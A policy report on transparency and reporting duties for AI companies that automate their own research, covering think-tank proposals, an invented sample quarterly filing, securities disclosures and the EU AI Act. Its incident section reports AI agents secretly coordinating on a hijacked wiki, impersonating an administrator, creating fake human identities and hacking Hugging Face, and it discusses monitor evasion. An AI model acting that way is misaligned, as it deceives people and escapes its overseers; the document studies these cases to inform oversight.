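The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, published an early plan. FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) was the joint work of a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little about frontier research. They proposed four measures:

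- Companies would announce when they first observed a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans, without explaining how they had achieved it.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary.
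- The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks.

The first measure is the most relevant to automated research because it applies when a company first sees a capability, rather than when it releases a product. A company whose model could run a research project alone would have to announce this if its safety plan listed that capability. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. But research can speed up gradually without any single new capability, so a company could double its pace without having to announce anything. FAI proposed the measures as either law or voluntary commitments, and attached no penalty to a false or missing announcement.

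METR has been asking companies for more information since at least January 2025. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it urged them to publish policies on how they decide to scale up, disclose dangerous capabilities and manage internal use. It did not ask them to reveal everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Two months later, METR's *AI action plan comment* asked the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research.

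METR has also published a proposal for giving people outside the companies better information about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its pilot study of four companies as a model for periodic assessments. METR considered such assessments much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. It also concluded from the pilot that future assessments needed clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see.

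### What to disclose about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) gives a detailed list of questions for companies to answer. The list covers any model that a company uses for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the model too. The more common definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a company could stop reporting on a model by releasing it.

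On capabilities, companies would explain how their internal models relate to their public ones and where the internal ones are much stronger. They would also report scores on a few research and coding benchmarks, and the share of internal compute that these models use. Outsiders could then spot a sudden jump and trace which models helped build which successors. However, a reported shift in compute might reveal a new training run or push rivals to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only broad summaries of compute and give the details to regulators or assessors bound by confidentiality agreements.

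On usage, companies would list the kinds of tasks they give their models and say whether the models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They would also report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These disclosures would help outsiders judge how much damage an internal accident could do, but they could also expose a company's working methods or attract criticism for weak oversight. General descriptions would protect the methods, but Charnock and colleagues accept that no format can prevent a regulator from disliking what it learns.

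The questions on safety mitigations cover which safeguards a company uses, how it has tried to defeat them, and how its models score on tests of misalignment. Outside experts can find weaknesses that a company has missed. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But a full description of a monitor would also help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing how a company trains its models to behave well, which reveals few specific weaknesses, and sharing the details of its monitors only through secure channels.

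Governance disclosures cover prohibited uses, who has access to internal models, which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond to them. They can reveal concrete precautions, such as the 24 hours Anthropic set aside to test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. But disclosure could backfire if a company avoided examining its practices so that it would have nothing bad to report. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews to reduce this temptation.

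For companies that find the full list too demanding, they would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safety mitigations does it use?
- What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Outsiders would learn the most about who controls the development of the next model from the answer to the last question, which is the only one of the four that requires a number. A company can answer the other three with vague descriptions.

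Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They prefer a separate report to an extra section in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, because much internal research is not directly connected to any one release. They leave "significant change" largely undefined, but one option they discuss is to require an update whenever a change invalidates the company's published safety case, with a longer report for a larger increase in risk.

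### Reporting to the government

Pistillo and colleagues propose that a task force at CAISSI define the reports. Companies would use common measures to report how much review and decision-making people still do. They could send the results confidentially to the government, publish them in the safety documents that state laws require, or do both. Independent or government assessors would check the reports. A task force can revise a standard more quickly than Congress can amend a statute, but companies would not have to comply with the standard unless a law required it.

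*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law modeled on two reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a quarterly report and a short report after an important event. Developers would file figures on automated research every quarter, and would file an update within four business days of discovering a material change in automation.

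The duty would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both would limit the law to a handful of companies. The regulator would revise the compute threshold periodically, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

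ARI proposes that companies base their filings on figures an inspector can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. Companies could include their own estimates of how many researchers AI agents replace, but only as a supplement. In each filing, they would also assess human oversight against set conditions, including whether people can intervene before AI work enters the wider research process and whether the volume and speed of that work leave them time to check it.

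Most of each filing would stay confidential, with public summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could examine a company's records if a filing looked suspicious. Companies would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for correcting an honest mistake or solely for making a truthful disclosure. ARI does not say how large the penalties should be, but a fine would deter little if it were small compared with the value of a few months' lead over competitors.

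| Proposal | What companies report | To whom | How often | Who reports | If a report is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI | New capabilities, training goals and safety cases | The public | When a new capability appears | Frontier developers | No stated penalty |
| METR's company-wide assessments | Internal evidence about misalignment risk | METR, which publishes its conclusions | Periodically | Companies that agree to take part | METR can disclose that a company made redactions |
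| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance | The public in summary, regulators and assessors in detail | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Frontier developers | No new penalty, but a written record that regulators can use later |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Human review and decision-making | Government, the public or both | In time for government to act | Frontier developers | Assessors check accuracy and completeness |
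| ARI | Checkable measures of automation and oversight | A federal regulator, with some public summaries | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Developers above both size limits | Penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records |

ARI's proposal is the strongest on enforcement but weaker on public disclosure, because people outside government would mostly see figures on how fast a company is automating its research only in combined form.

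### The federal bills and California's recommendation

Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, and it was still a proposal in November. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would require developers to have safety frameworks, provide for independent verification organisations, and let the Secretary of Commerce use emergency powers over AI. They suggest that companies use the required frameworks to disclose how far they have handed their research to agents. But a framework is mainly a statement of policy, so a company could describe in detail how it reviews agents' work without revealing how much of that work it reviewed last quarter.

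The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the same month, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security instead. Pistillo and colleagues expect governments to need such powers if, for example, agents cause more problems than a company's reviewers can handle.

ARI's blueprint shows how Congress could limit an emergency power of this kind. A senior official could order a company to stop developing, internally using or releasing a model, or to withdraw one already in service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

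Such orders would come too late for many incidents. In the case OpenAI disclosed in September, less than three hours passed between the agent's action and the end of the run. No official could have learned of the action, assessed it and issued an order in that time. Emergency powers are more useful against a danger that lasts for days or weeks, such as a company's continued use of a model after its safeguards have failed. A regulator could also persuade a court more easily if it already had several quarters of figures on how the company normally worked.

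Representative George Whitesides's bipartisan bill, announced in August 2026, is aimed more closely at automated research because it is intended to monitor self-improving AI systems. Its effect will depend largely on how it defines self-improvement. No system yet meets Anthropic's definition, so a reporting duty based on it would produce no reports until research was fully automated. A law meant to give early warning needs the broader definition that Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu has used, which current models already meet. Otherwise, data collection will start after the period that governments most wanted to observe.

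In mid-November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require developers to report automation levels. Companies would not have to comply unless the requirement were given legal force. Automation levels would measure how much of the work AI leads, which safety frameworks and agent counts do not. But the state would have to specify the tasks and who grades them. Otherwise a company could lower its reported automation by defining close supervision loosely, which would move tasks from AL4 to AL3 without changing how anyone worked.

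### Whistleblowers and incident reports

All of these reports start from a company's own account of itself, which employees can contradict if the law protects them. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that much stronger whistleblower protection would help assure the public that companies were following their own policies. FAI recommended the whistleblower terms in the final version of SB 1047, which covered employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks.

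The difference between violations and risks matters because accelerating research is legal. ARI's plan would legally protect employees who disclose violations, and their reports could trigger an inspection. It would protect an engineer who disclosed a quarterly figure they knew was false, since filing it would be illegal, but might not protect a colleague who thought that accurate figures showed a reckless pace. FAI's broader wording could cover both employees.

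Incident reports are useful because they concern particular events, which are harder to present favourably than a yearly trend. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Some of their edits imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September 2026.

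A legal deadline would have removed OpenAI's discretion over when to disclose the episode, if the law counted it as an incident. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. A definition of "incident" limited to physical harm would probably exclude the wiki, even though a regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about agents that coordinate in secret and impersonate people.

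The duty should also extend beyond developers. Moody reports that agents created fake human identities during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body to which a rule covering only companies would not have applied.

Incidents can also lead to closer investigation. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR examined the agents' behaviour. METR's president, Chris Painter, then discussed the case before a Senate subcommittee and said that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Incident reports provide this information, but they cannot replace regularly reported figures, because research can accelerate for a long time without an incident.

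### A sample quarterly report

The report below shows what a filing might contain. The company, Example AI, and all the figures are invented. The last column follows ARI's division between confidential figures and public summaries on safety and oversight.

| Measure | April to June | July to September | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup compared with 2025, with range | 1.7x (1.3 to 2.4) | 1.9x (1.4 to 2.8) | Regulator |
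| Research compute that agents use without approval for each experiment | 14% | 22% | Regulator |
| Tasks that AI leads (AL4) | 31% | 38% | Regulator |
| Lines of research in which AI leads every task | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Regulator |
| Changes to the training pipeline | 5,000 | 9,000 | Regulator |
| Share of those changes that a human expert reviewed | 64% | 41% | Public |
| Planted flaws that both monitors and people missed | 6 of 100 | 9 of 100 | Public |
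| Median time from a monitor's flag to a fix | 5 hours | 11 hours | Public |
| Staff's median estimate of their own uplift | 3x | 4x | Regulator |

The company also states that it has not changed its definitions since the previous quarter. In August it filed a separate notice that AI now led every task in one line of research, the selection of training data.

Members of the public would see that human review had fallen from 64% to 41% and might conclude that the reviewers had become careless. The regulator could work out that the reviewers had reviewed more changes than before, 3,690 instead of 3,200, but that the number of unreviewed changes had almost tripled, from 1,800 to 5,310. Publishing the total number of changes would let everyone see both facts, but it would also reveal something about the pace of the company's research.

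The rise in missed flaws from six to nine could easily be chance, because only 100 flaws were planted in each quarter. The same change in percentage would be hard to dismiss if 1,000 had been planted each quarter. The slower fixes deserve more attention, especially since the amount of unreviewed work also grew. A regulator with this report would probably first ask who checks the agents that select the training data, since a flaw there could pass to the successor.

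### Burden, flattery and comparability

Companies may object that reporting takes too much time. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much work reporting would take, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and decides how to measure their use. Later reports could reuse test results and documents that the company already produces. The leading developers already collect much of this information. Anthropic, for example, grades its research tasks, and OpenAI counts agent use. ARI's spending threshold also exempts small companies.

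Some of the measures would still take staff time away from safety work. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week, or 650 a quarter. If the company planted 1,000 flaws each quarter and only a tenth of them reached those reviewers, the test would take up about 15% of their normal workload. The company could hire more reviewers, but that would cost money.

The definition of a material change would also affect the reporting burden. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. If every five-point rise required a notice, a company changing at that rate would file one about every five weeks. With a ten-point threshold, the company would file one about every ten weeks, only slightly more often than the quarterly reports. A regulator could limit the number of notices by requiring them only for qualitative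 changes, such as the first line of research that AI leads from start to finish.

A more serious objection is that companies will choose figures that make them look good. For example, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

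Nothing in the public statement was necessarily false, so ARI's penalty for knowingly false statements would not have applied. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold them to what they wrote. But this accountability gives little protection against accurate but selective statements. Prescribing the form of the answer is a better remedy. If Anthropic had been required to publish its estimate with a range and the calculation behind it, as Example AI does for its regulator, readers could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

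Companies could also avoid reporting bad figures by not running the tests that would produce them. ARI would not punish a truthful disclosure, but a worrying one could still lead to an inspection or stricter reporting. A company that never planted flaws would have no miss rate to report. The law would therefore have to require companies to run the tests as well as report the results.

Figures from different companies may also be impossible to compare. OpenAI counts agent workdays per researcher and Anthropic grades tasks by automation level, and nobody can convert one into the other. Even METR, which had access to four companies in its pilot, tried not to invite comparisons between them. More fundamentally, Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk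 that anyone could cleanly verify.

Common definitions would help with the first problem. ARI would put broad categories in the statute and let the regulator set and revise the detailed measures. This flexibility matters because a benchmark written into law could saturate before Congress replaced it. Charnock and colleagues warn that the two benchmarks they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be approaching saturation.

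Until common definitions exist, each company's own trend is still useful if its definitions stay the same. When a company changes one, it should recalculate the previous quarter's figure by the new method and publish both. Charnock and colleagues warn that comparison also lets a company point to a rival with weaker safeguards to argue that its own are good enough. ARI's minimum standards would weaken that argument, because a regulator would judge each company against the standard rather than against its least careful competitor.

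## Why developers withhold or publicise speedup figures

A developer may advertise one figure about its research and conceal another. Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift in April, but in November it removed most of METR's evidence on how fast its models were improving. Both choices served the company's interests, so a reporting law has to anticipate which figures companies will want to hide or exaggerate.

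### Reasons for silence

A company may withhold a speedup figure because the evidence behind it often reveals methods that rivals could copy, even though the figure itself does not. Companies also guard their compute figures, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pretraining, according to Chan and colleagues.

Even a bare ratio gives rivals useful information. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) used the doubling to estimate how much labour had sped up, without having seen the redacted evidence, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Using reasoning much like Greenblatt's, Cotra assumed that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because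 faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A rival could do the same calculation and decide to spend much more on automation.

A foreign government could use a company's speedup ratio to judge how far ahead the company is, and whether to put more money into its own developers or into stealing the company's models. Details of the company's security and monitoring would help a thief more than the ratio would.

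A high figure could also prompt regulation. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. A company's own safety framework can create a similar incentive. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, search for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and undertake ambitious security research once it reaches its acceleration threshold. A company just below such a threshold has a reason to report a lower figure. This does not prove that Anthropic did so in August. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

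The first company to disclose also bears costs that others avoid. Suppose each company's disclosure is worth $60 million to every developer, because better-informed legislators write more workable laws, but costs the company that makes it $80 million in lost secrets and extra scrutiny. If only one of two companies discloses, it loses $20 million and its rival gains $60 million. If both disclose, each gains $40 million. Both would prefer this to neither disclosing, but each does better by not disclosing, whatever the other does. A company could therefore sincerely support a disclosure law while refusing to disclose first.

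### Reasons for publicity

A fast pace attracts researchers, who want to see their ideas tested quickly. A developer that sells coding agents can also cite its own engineers' use of them as evidence that they work. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on research benchmarks to publish them for marketing and recruitment, while companies with weak results may omit them. Trials that compare people with AI systems are riskier to publish. If teams of people and AI do much better than AI alone, that could undermine the marketing of autonomous agents. If AI alone does best, the result could alarm people about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

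Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as much less sensitive than records of defects and subversion. Unless the law requires them to disclose more, companies will therefore tend to publish speedup estimates, which are often unreliable, and withhold the data that would show how well people oversee the work.

Investors are another audience for speedup figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also committed about $895 billion, almost all of it to compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so the company needs investors to expect enormous growth, and faster research gives them one reason to do so.

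Companies may also publicise acceleration to persuade governments to act, so a speedup figure can be a sincere warning as well as an advertisement. Brinsa notes that when Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to slow down, he named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. The company therefore has an interest in convincing governments to restrain its rivals too.

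### Securities filings

A company that offers shares to the US public normally has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the law required it to include, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

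When Anthropic (2026) submitted its first draft on 1 June, it did so confidentially. The public version followed almost five months later, on 26 October. It devoted 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and told investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. What Anthropic told investors about acceleration then changed twice in about two weeks:

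- On 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

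Zinner compared the three versions and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected progress, but someone who read only the system card could easily have been misled.

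Securities law may partly explain the lack of an announcement. A company that promotes itself outside its prospectus while preparing to sell shares risks making an illegal offer. Even Anthropic's notice of its draft in June relied on a rule that limits such notices to a few basic facts.

Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Securities law does not specifically require companies to report a research speedup, automation levels or the share of AI work that people review. These figures are relevant to disclosure only if they are material, and even then a company can often describe the risk without publishing its calculations. The SEC does not vouch for the technical claims either, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement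 on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading on the Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a listed company, it must file the two kinds of report on which ARI modelled its proposal. Crossing a safety threshold is not among the events that require a prompt report, so the company could often hold such news until its next quarterly report, which must include material changes to its risk factors.

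Developers that have not offered shares to the public file none of these documents. A developer inside a much larger company could more easily argue that its research pace is not material to the whole business. Investors' interests also differ from the public's, and they may welcome a speedup that increases both profits and danger. Even so, the threat of lawsuits probably helped produce a plainer statement about acceleration than the one in Anthropic's public risk report from August.

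### Answers to the secrecy objection

Governments and companies have several ways to share evidence without publishing all of it:

| Design | Concern it meets | Concern it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government | Rivals do not see the details | Spies have a new target, and the public learns little |
| Industry-wide aggregates | No company's figure appears by itself | Outsiders cannot tell which company is accelerating |
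| Trusted intermediaries | Experts can check unpublished evidence | Readers have to trust the experts, and companies can refuse access unless the law requires it |
| Delayed publication | Old methods are less useful to rivals | Warnings arrive late |
| Limited redaction rights | Companies can protect specific secrets | Companies can leave evidence out of a report altogether |

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest starting with AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending.

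Aggregate figures work poorly when there are only a few companies. Suppose three companies report speedups of 1.2, 1.3 and 3.5, and the government publishes the average, 2.0. The public cannot see that one company has pulled far ahead, but that company can use its own figure to work out that its rivals average 1.25. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. The government would need to keep the separate figures to know which company to investigate.

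Delaying publication involves a similar trade-off. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies first tell auditors and regulators how their internal models relate to their public ones, then publish this information after a short delay. If research moved twice as fast as before, a six-month delay would hide what used to be a year's worth of progress. But secrets also lose their value sooner when research moves faster, so a rule could shorten the delay as the speedup rises.

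An intermediary can test a company's reasons for secrecy. METR reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and found that, on balance, the company's publicly stated reasons justified them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the underlying evidence. A company can therefore easily avoid a limit on redactions unless the law also specifies what evidence a report must contain.

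Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law that would let companies redact system cards to protect public safety or the safety and security of the model. Anthropic made its November redactions to avoid accelerating other developers. It could argue that faster rivals endanger the public, but by that reasoning almost any useful research result would qualify for redaction. A regulator would have to decide how much danger justifies a redaction.

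None of these designs removes developers' fear that a bad figure will lead to intervention. Confidential reporting may even increase it, because the figures go to the people who can act on them.

### Disclosure and the incentive not to look

Charnock and colleagues warn that this fear could also discourage companies from looking for risks. Securities filings could have the same effect, since a company that never measures its research pace is less likely to find a fact it must tell investors.

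The risk that companies won't collect evidence varies with the kind of evidence. Companies need to know how much compute they use and whether their agents finish tasks, so they will collect these figures anyway. They have less commercial reason to find out how often their reviewers miss sabotage. Disclosure can also improve behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit.

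Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA collects safety reports from pilots and others and removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. An AI regulator could similarly waive penalties for flaws that developers find and promptly report, but still require them to fix the flaws. This would encourage developers to look for flaws, but it would not help with a risk so serious that the regulator would have to stop the research.

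### Making developers share their internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency is meant to change developers' incentive to automate research in the first place. Once a developer deployed a model internally, it would also have to offer the model to researchers at rival developers. It could keep its training methods secret but would lose exclusive use of the model.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and another has the best scientific data. Today, the first company can use its coding model to improve its scientific model and overtake the second. Under the sharing rule, the second company could use the same coding model with its better data to stay ahead. Each company would be tempted to let the other pay for research automation and spend its own money on advantages it did not have to share. If all companies did this, research automation would slow down even without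 a legal limit on its pace.

There is evidence that exclusive access matters. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has told investors it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement.

But free-riding will slow research only if an exclusive lead is a large part of what companies gain. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop, earns $7 billion from customers and gives its owner a lead over rivals worth another $6 billion. The company makes $3 billion, so it builds the model. If a sharing rule eliminated the value of the lead, the company would lose $3 billion and have no reason to build the model. If customers paid $12 billion, the company would build it with or without the rule. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion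 in one quarter suggests that customers alone provide a strong incentive to develop better coding models.

In the short term, the rule could speed up the industry, because companies that had fallen behind would gain better tools. Having more companies near the frontier would also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. However, one company would find it harder to gain sole control of the most powerful systems.

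The rule would be difficult to enforce. A company could offer rivals a weakened version, charge an extreme price or limit their use of it. It might also describe months of internal work as testing rather than deployment. Even honest sharing would not make companies equal, since one with more chips could run many more copies of the same model. Each new group of users would also create another opportunity for theft.

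If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese developers could still automate without sharing. An agreement between the two countries could cover Chinese developers too, and checking access to finished models would require less inspection than checking full research openness between states. Inspectors would still need to determine whether a company was hiding a better model.

The stronger argument for sharing is that outsiders could test internal models. OpenAI used the model behind the Hugging Face attack only internally, and outside safety teams with access to it might have found the problem sooner. Governments could gain much of this benefit by requiring access for independent evaluators, without giving every competitor a better research tool.

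## What existing laws and codes require

Some governments can already compel developers to disclose information about their internal models, but none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a company to report how fast its research is moving or how much of that research AI does. The EU has the widest powers, but lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover a model that stays inside the company. California's and New York's laws clearly cover internal use but don't mention automated research.

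### When the EU's AI Act covers an internal model

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties apply from 2 August 2025. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold, even if training has not ended.

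The EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, interprets this as leaving models in research, development or prototyping outside the Act until then. On this narrow reading, a company could use a model internally for years without having to give the EU any information about it.

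*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues for a wider reading, relying mainly on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A model that does research needs tools, computing power and access to code, so in practice it is almost always part of such a system.

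Pistillo also considers a second argument, that the Act defines placing on the market broadly enough that it might include any business use. The Commission's guidelines give use for "internal processes" as an example. He finds this reading less persuasive because it would erase most of the difference between placing a model on the market and putting a system into service.

Recital 97 also gives developers a counterargument. It says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research agents fit this description, and regulators could reply that the agents are building the next product. The outcome might then depend on whether "essential" means that the company could not have built the product without the agents,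 which would be hard to show while people can still do the same work more slowly.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where a company uses its agents and their output. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would cover a US company if engineers in its Paris office used the internal agents, and possibly if they only used research that the agents had produced in California. A company that kept both the agents and their output away from its European staff would have a much stronger argument that the Act doesn't apply to it.

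### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that a provider has built "specifically" for scientific research and uses for that "sole purpose". Developers could argue that their research agents meet this description.

Pistillo replies that the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which it does regulate once a system is in service. To separate the two, he draws on a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats improving a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, training a deliberately misaligned model to study it would be exempt, but finding ways to use AI chips more efficiently would not. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also conclude that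 using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption.

Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. The purpose of research can also change after the work is done. An agent might discover a new way for models to learn, and the company might only later decide to build its next product on it.

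The words "specifically" and "sole" are a firmer basis for regulation than the comparison with chemicals. A general-purpose model that both runs experiments and writes product code does not have a sole purpose, however science is defined. The exemption would be more useful to a company that trained a separate model only for research, although that research would still have to be scientific rather than product-oriented.

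Article 2(8) contains a different exemption, for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. It may cover a successor still in training, but it does not cover the model running the training. The same training run could therefore be exempt as development of the successor but regulated as use of the model running it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

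The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how providers can meet the Act's duties. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the 2025 workshop, describes the code as voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

The Code specifies four systemic risks that all signatories must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An appendix lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk, not as a fifth risk. Signatories therefore have to consider these capabilities when they analyse a covered model, but mainly as a possible cause of another risk.

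The Code comes closest to requiring disclosure of automated research in its rules on Model Reports. Signatories send these reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Pistillo, a report must describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A company could satisfy both requirements in a few sentences, without giving any figures.

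A Model Report is due when the company places the model on the market, so its timing depends on the unresolved question of scope. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mostly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how it manages risk. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. In the framework, the company also has to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now.

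Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if a material change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable. Letting an agent train its next model might be such a change, but the company is the first to judge whether it is. Kwon and Casper describe how easily rules of this kind can miss gradual change. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it and connect it to new tools every day. By March its abilities could be very different, even if no single update seemed material.

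Deadlines are firmer for serious incidents, which signatories must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists what counts as serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Faster research alone does not meet this definition.

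### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, based on its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

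Officials could use these powers to get the figures that a Model Report leaves out, but they need to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, because a regulator may need information about an internal model to prove that it has the authority to demand that information. The problem would be worse with a company that had released little and said nothing than with the largest developers, which the Commission already knows and which publish some figures on their automated research.

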